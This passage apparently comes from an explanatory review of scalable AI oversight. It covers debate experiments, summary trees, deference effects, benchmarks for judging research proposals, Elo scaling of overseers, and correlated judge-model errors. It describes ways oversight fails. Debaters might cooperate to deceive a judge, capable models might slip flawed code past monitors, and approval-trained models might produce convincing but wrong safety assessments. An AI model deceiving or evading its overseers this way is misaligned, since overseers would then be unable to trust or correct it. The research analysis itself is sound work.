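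Even small error rates add up over several steps. If each step preserves a claim 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the claim is still intact after three steps about 86% of the time (0.95³). Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries from any individual step, which they attribute to accumulated errors. On 40 popular books from 2020, their best model's summaries were on average much worse than people's, though a little over 5% of them scored 6 out of 7.

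Summarizing a book in stages may also leave out some true claims. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary may miss one of the book's main themes. An automated overseer that checked claims against the same tree of summaries would then reject a correct claim about that theme because none of the summaries mentioned it.

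The tree of summaries does help with checking isolated facts. A person who doubts the marriage proposal can trace it through the tree to the original passage and read the surrounding pages. This makes a suspected error easy to confirm, but the person still has to work out which of the many claims to suspect.

### Debates with exact quotations

Debate is another approach to scalable oversight. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with difficult questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if the same words appeared in the story.

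They compared debate with consultancy, a method from Michael and colleagues (2023) in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

| What the judge received | Language model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Arguments from one adviser | 54% | 78% |
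| A debate between two models | 76% | 88% |

A language model that had read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap between a judge who knew nothing about the story and one who had read it. Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, because in that setting persuasion helped the wrong answers more than the right ones.

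*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) instructs the judge not to trust unverified quotations. As with the quotation rule for checkers, verification guarantees only that the words occur in the source. It is a very reliable test of surface overlap, since a debater can't pass it with invented words.

But a debater can still mislead by choosing what to quote. If the question is whether Ostley Bridge ever reopened, a debater arguing that it stayed shut could quote "Engineers closed it in June 1968", and the program would verify the quotation. The opponent could then quote "traffic returned three years later". In consultancy, a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer has no reason to mention that sentence, which may partly explain why debate worked better.

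Exact quotation also leaves the reasoning to the judge, and a claim that condenses a long text may need more quotations than fit in a debate. The stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long, and each debater had at most 450 words over three rounds, which is enough to quote a decisive passage but perhaps not to establish a theme that runs through the whole story.

Two earlier experiments had less success: *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). In the single-turn version, people read arguments with snippets from the passage and could look at the passage itself for only 90 seconds. After a pilot round of the two-turn version, 28 judges described how they had decided. Many relied on the snippets, mostly to rule out an answer, and several said they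 had chosen the more detailed answer.

Detail is another cue that is easy to see but doesn't always indicate truth. These reports support the first step of the argument as it applies to people, although they are only people's own accounts of their reasoning. They also show that giving judges pieces of the source isn't enough to make debate work. Khan and colleagues changed the number of rounds and the judge's access to the text, among other things, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference.

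Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, point out that an oversight method can look successful when the overseer does very little. A person might answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. If k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy on the others, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions (k = 40%) and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 80% of which are right (m = 80%). Together they get 88% right. If the model also scores 80% on the questions the person knows, the pair does better than the model alone. But the person accepts every wrong answer they couldn't have corrected unaided, and scalable oversight is meant to catch those answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that this strategy probably contributed to the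 study's positive results.

Deference to the more capable model can't explain the results of Khan and colleagues. Deferring to an adviser who is wrong half the time would give an accuracy of 50%, and in a debate the judge has to disagree with one of the two models. A good test of oversight needs to rule out deference in this way, because otherwise agreement with a mostly accurate model can pass for checking.

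In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Access to sources doesn't help much if people mainly notice the passages that agree with the answer they have just read. Recchia and colleagues say the experiment, which covered only simple methods, reveals little about scalable oversight in general.

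### Judging work that has no source

A research proposal doesn't have to follow from a document, so it has no source to overlap with. Results about summary checkers therefore can't transfer directly to judging proposals. At most, the claim that overseers rely on a surface cue might transfer, with some other cue in place of overlap.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

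The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models did about as well as guessing. Each model's margin of error is roughly ten percentage points.

Some of the errors come from an easily visible cue, the question that prompted each proposal. Baig and colleagues told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question, but the models often did so anyway. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

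Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 different-question pairs right. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. A model that couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones would get about nine by guessing. Fable 5 seems instead to be following the wrong cue, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

The pattern resembles what Yu and colleagues found in search judges, which gave high ratings to passages that repeated the query. However, TASTE measures attention to whether a proposal answers its question, which depends on meaning as well as shared words. It shows that models can give too much weight to an easy cue when no source exists, but not that they rely on surface overlap.

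The labels are also much weaker than in most tests of summary checkers. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. The 77% figure is an estimate that combines scores from people who often had not rated both proposals. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The published schedule did allow only 150 minutes for 15 proposals. With more time, both people and models might have judged differently.

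Larger collections are becoming available. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, labeled using reviewers' soundness scores. The larger size makes chance results less likely, but the labels are still people's opinions. Someone who disputes a label on a summary can check the source, whereas the only way to settle a dispute about a proposal may be to carry out the research.

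Models do much better when experiments can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. A separate program wrote the code, so programming skill made less difference. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

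This result makes it less likely that a lack of knowledge about research explains why models do badly on TASTE. But the two tests involve different models and different skills. In *TasteVal*, poor ideas lead to poor measured results, which the model can see and respond to, while an overseer choosing between two proposals gets no such feedback.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference could matter for safety. It concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train a model on people's approval of such work, the model learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this could produce a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous system, even if no model is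 trying to deceive anyone.

This part of their paper is an argument about future systems, not an experiment. But the entailment reward that Roit and colleagues used had a similar effect on a small scale, because most of the errors left after training were ones the reward model missed. People could discover this because they could check the summaries against the articles. They might have nothing as reliable to check an assessment of a new AI system's safety against.

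### Will stronger overseers outgrow the shortcut?

Both overseers and the models they check improve in practice, but the four-step argument treats the overseer as fixed. An overseer that understands paraphrases has little need to rely on shared words. Larger entailment models largely stopped making the errors that HANS tests for, and some of the newest LLM judges are far less likely than older ones to let their own knowledge override a reference answer.

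Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found a similar improvement in debate. They used the Elo system from chess to rate each model as a debater and as a judge, and compared both ratings with a rating of the model's general ability. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This also held on two other question sets, but on a fourth neither skill changed much with capability.

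In the Elo system, the chance that an overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower than the model it oversees would win only 9% of the time. From their results, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of a model 400 points higher in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, including finding hidden flaws in code. Debate therefore favours the overseer, but oversight would still fail about half the time, and the chance of success falls as the gap grows.

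Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the results for debaters are flat partly because of the design, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. They also note that real debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. In the code game, more capable models improved more as attackers than as overseers, mainly because they more often produced flawed code that still worked. So even if overseers improve in general, they may not keep up on every task.

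An overseer that can recognize "a pair of supports" as a paraphrase of "two piers" will keep that ability when the model it checks becomes more capable. Overseers can therefore permanently stop relying on surface overlap to judge paraphrases. Inferences remain a problem because a more capable model can always draw conclusions that take more steps or more evidence than its overseer can follow. The overseer may then have to rely on an easier cue, such as wording, detail or how confident the answer sounds.

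Stronger overseers may also share the mistakes of the models they check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, adjusting for chance agreement. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and models' mistakes became more alike as capability increased.

Suppose that 10% of a model's claims are wrong and that its overseer independently misses one error in ten. Then 1% of all claims are errors that the overseer accepts. If the overseer instead shares half of the model's mistakes and misses a tenth of the rest, the figure is 5% + 0.5% = 5.5%. These shared mistakes don't depend on shared wording. If the model and the overseer both misread the request for a dance as a marriage proposal, they would agree however the summary phrased it, so an overseer could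 pass every test for overlap dependence and still accept the error.
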